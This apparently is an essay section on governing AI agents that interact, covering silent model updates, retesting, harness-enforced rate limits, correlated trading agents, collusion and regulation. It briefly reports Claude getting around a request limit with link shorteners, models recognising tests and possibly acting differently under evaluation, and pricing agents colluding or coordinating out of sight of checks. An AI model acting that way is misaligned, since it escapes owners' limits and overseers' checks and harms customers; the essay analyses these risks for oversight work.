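An inverter that passes a test keeps the same control program until somebody installs a new one. The owner of an AI agent, however, may not know when the model behind it changes, because providers update models under unchanged names (Kaplan, 2026, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*).

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o evaluated an agent that adapts to feedback. In May 2026 the evaluations strongly affected the agent's preferences. In June the same experiment, using the same dated model name, showed no effect in any of eight repeats. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation, though OpenAI has not confirmed one. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Anthropic's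 Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. This is weaker evidence of an update, because a model can produce different code each time without one.

Retesting therefore has to separate real changes from chance. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of test requests for which the new version chooses a different outcome from the old one. For a rule on overload, the outcomes could be "wait", "retry at once" and "look for another way in". If the outcome changes for 6% of requests after an update, that may be due to chance, since Kaplan cites a study in which unchanged models disagreed with themselves 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Kaplan's method first compares two samples from the same model to measure how much difference chance alone produces. The RADE measure also cannot detect a change within one outcome, such as a wait that falls from 60 seconds to 5.

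*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes the strictest response, suspending an agent whenever its model's version changes and reinstating it only after it passes new checks. Higher-risk agents get no exceptions. The rule resembles the EU's requirement to retest a trading algorithm after a material change. The proposal works only if the agent's owner learns of the change, so providers would have to be required to announce updates.

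An agent's behaviour can depend on its settings as well as its version. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With up to three-quarters of the advice harmful, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. When step-by-step reasoning was switched off, the same model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. An agent could therefore pass a conformity test and then behave differently when its owner turns reasoning down to save money. Kaplan tested the model with chat questions on topics such as self-interest and accepting shutdown, so it is unknown whether the time an agent waits for a busy server would change in the same way.

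### Tests that a model recognises

A test also loses value if the model can recognise it as a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at telling them apart, and each company's newest model did best. The experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they behave differently during one. Evaluators already take the possibility of different behaviour seriously, though. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because its output so often included statements that it was being tested.

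A model's ability to recognise tests matters less when somebody can check the rule during normal operation. A service can count an agent's requests from its own logs, and the count is valid whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. NERC's ride-through standard relies partly on such checks, using recordings of real disturbances. A rule that specifies only outward behaviour, such as "after a refusal, send at most half as often", can be checked this way.

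### Limits outside the model

Owners can avoid much of the difficulty by enforcing the rule in the agent's harness instead of relying on the model to follow it. The harness is the software that turns a model's output into actions and returns the results, and it can count requests and impose the waits. Because this code does not change when the model does, one conformity test stays valid through many model updates. Mori and Johnson reached a similar conclusion from their bar experiments. They sorted 154 agents into aggressive, conservative and opportunistic types, found none that behaved like the steady random baseline, and argued for combining language models with other kinds of safeguards.

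An outside limit also makes the calculations easier. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that tests provide evidence of safety only under specific conditions, and that AI needs the formal stability analysis engineers use for other controllers. Nobody can yet write equations for a large language model that are accurate enough for such an analysis. But if harnesses hold 10,000 agents to one request every ten seconds each, the agents together cannot send more than 1,000 requests per second on average, whatever the models do.

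But the limit has to cover every route. Claude got around one such limit with link shorteners, and an agent that can run code can write its own program to send requests. The limit therefore works best where traffic leaves the owner's systems or enters the shared one. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, proposes such a checkpoint for buildings, where an independent simulation of the building checks each command before it reaches the equipment. Where harm would be physical, Ghoroghi prefers making violations impossible to punishing them afterwards. The checkpoint can be wrong, so somebody has to audit it, and owners need a way to appeal when it blocks a harmless command.

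### Testing agents together

Even a reliable test of one agent can miss what happens when agents interact in a group. Reid and colleagues recommend shared test environments in which several organisations' agents run together under realistic conditions. Without a shared environment, an organisation can simulate the other agents, for instance with copies of its own, but the result depends on its guesses about how the others behave.

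Testing agents jointly would be slow. Philip and colleagues took about two weeks to test twelve internet services against one another and against copies of themselves, a total of 78 pairs. A hundred agent products would make 5,050 pairs, which would take about two and a half years at the same pace, and pairwise tests would miss failures that need more than two parties. The results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its test alongside a handful of competitors but faces dozens six months later. Joint testing probably makes more sense for the few models and harnesses on which most agents run than for every agent.

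### Identifying and restricting agents

The service in the example could protect compliers only because it recognised the rule-breakers. An owner who registers ten identities can have each one wait ten seconds between requests and still send a request every second without formally breaking the rule. Signed requests help only if each signature can be traced to a real owner.

Without enforcement, agents that show restraint tend to lose to more aggressive ones. *CCA Reimagined* (2026) used language models to control how fast internet senders transmit. These senders shared a link fairly among themselves, but conventional algorithms that speed up more aggressively took bandwidth from them. Reid and colleagues want platforms to enforce limits on agents for the same reason.

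Withdrawing an offending agent's permission has an effect only if something checks the permission again before each transaction. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Each company holds only its own agents' records, so after a failure investigators can link the records only if the companies have agreed on common identifiers.

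Owners can still limit their exposure to agents that remain anonymous. Reid and colleagues recommend a written policy on which unknown agents an organisation's own agents may deal with, how much may be at stake and what should make them withdraw. Services could limit capacity in the same way, for example by giving unsigned requests no more than a fifth of it. A flood of anonymous agents could then exhaust that fifth but leave the rest for agents with known owners.

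### Agents that respond in step

Random waits stop agents from acting at the same instant, but the agents may still make the same decision. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that followed the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining parts were correlated between models, more strongly for more capable ones. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging over more models reduced the variation, but only to about half that of a single model, because the shared part does not cancel out.

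The correlation may be smaller in practice. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers per model, which removes much of the randomness that would make individual agents differ. The scenarios also varied in price trends and analysts' views, so some of the agreement may be a sensible reaction to the same facts. And the 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they overlap heavily and provide weaker statistical evidence than their number suggests.

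A market simulation by Ross and colleagues shows why agreement among traders can be good or bad. When language-model traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random, prices followed the true value more closely. The researchers then gave every trader the same false commentary in every round, which claimed that the stated value was 25–30% above the true one and told them to act on the lower value. In this severe test, with only language-model traders in the market, the average price error grew to five to seven times what random traders produced. No trader acted too often or too fast, so a limit on request rates would not have caught the problem.

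Nagaraj and Lee (2026), US Federal Reserve employees writing in a personal capacity, analyse the same danger mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. In their analysis, which uses illustrative numbers, agents built on one AI model carry a shared risk that does not shrink as more agents are added and that monitoring cannot remove. They recommend limiting dependence on any single AI model before problems occur. Their strongest result concerns harm that nobody can reverse or intercept, but an overloaded service recovers once the agents wait, so backoff and circuit breakers remain useful there.

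The two papers have conflicting implications for the remedy. If capable models from different companies behave alike, as Ross and colleagues found, spreading agents across suppliers would protect against a fault in one company's model but much less against a mistake that all the models share. If a shared mistake led the agents to sell, random delays would spread the selling over a longer period, as they spread the charging of electric cars, but the agents would sell the same amount. Limits on total positions would reduce the amount sold.

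### Collusion and other strategic conduct

The precedents fit much less well when agents bargain or set prices. An overload hurts almost everyone, including the rule-breakers if about half the agents in the example break the rule, whereas collusion benefits the agents' owners at their customers' expense. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after algorithmic pricing arrived. Those programs were not language models and had no explicit means of communicating, so each apparently learned that undercutting the others was unprofitable.

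A backoff rule is meant to produce mutual restraint, but among competing sellers mutual restraint is the harm. Collusive prices can also be very steady, so stability is not evidence that the market is working. A conformity test would require knowing what the competitive price should have been. Monitoring for prices that move together would produce false alarms whenever the sellers' costs rise together, and checking messages would miss collusion that happens without them. Reid and colleagues add that training agents to avoid such checks would encourage them to coordinate in less visible ways.

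Existing law may not fill the gap, because a law aimed at agreements is hard to apply when there is no agreement. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that agents from several firms may converge on similar strategies without collaborating, whereas correlated human behaviour is always intentional and competition law deters it. But humans can also act alike without agreeing to, as Chinese investors did when they rushed to sell in 2016.

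Owners can also undermine rules for handling overload by gaming them. If a service lets urgent requests wait less, as Wi-Fi does for voice calls, owners have a reason to make their agents mark everything as urgent. Treating all requests alike removes that incentive, but genuinely urgent requests then have to wait. Charging for priority would also discourage false claims, but it would favour wealthier owners.

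### Fixed rules and evolving norms

Li, Liu and colleagues think predefined rules are too narrow for agents that learn. They propose that agents start with simple norms, such as a penalty for hoarding a resource, and revise them through feedback from one another. In their example, self-driving cars from several makers learn by experiment how closely they may follow other cars and when to merge. The researchers acknowledge that this does not guarantee cooperation, because cars trained only for their own benefit could learn to exploit cooperative ones. They also acknowledge that the norms might never settle.

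Fixed numbers do go out of date. Germany's 50.2 Hz cut-off was sensible until solar power grew, and a ten-second wait fails when the number of agents multiplies. But a fixed rule can still let behaviour adapt. TCP's rule has kept much the same form since 1988, while the speeds it produces change from second to second. Norms that agents revise among themselves would be hard for outsiders to test, and pricing agents could well evolve towards collusion. A car maker would also have trouble defending a system that learns safe distances through minor collisions, a possibility that Li, Liu and colleagues mention.

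Ghoroghi offers a compromise that borrows from constitutions, in which some rules are hard to amend and govern how people may change ordinary rules, such as tariffs and access rights. For AI agents, the duty to send less after a refusal could be hard to change, while operators could adjust the length of the wait as needed. Ghoroghi leaves open which rules belong at which level.

### Voluntary rules and public authority

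Others doubt that any voluntary rules can work in open environments. Reid and colleagues attribute several failures there to the lack of anyone with the authority to issue identities, order a shutdown or set rules for the whole population, but they don't recommend policy. Nagaraj and Lee make an economic case for regulation. In their model, a firm bears only part of the damage when an attack spreads from it to others, so it spends too little on prevention. Ghoroghi adds that AI regulation mostly places duties on those who provide or use individual systems, and does not yet address harm from many compliant agents on the same infrastructure.

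The earlier cases partly support this view. Exchanges and grids rely on regulators, and large companies dropped the stricter half of the internet's voluntary norm once they had a reason to. When the problem is simply overload, though, a service can enforce its own limits as long as refusing requests takes few resources, and it has every reason to do so. Public authority seems more necessary for tasks that no single service can do, such as issuing identities that can be traced to a real owner, acting against collusion, and halting agents that belong to many companies.

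Regulators can make bad rules, as the German cut-off showed. Their authority is also limited to their own territory, which is a bigger problem for regulating an agent that can call a service in another country than for regulating a power station or an exchange. A national rule could bind the services in a country and, through them, the foreign agents that use them, much as radio regulators control equipment by restricting what may be sold.
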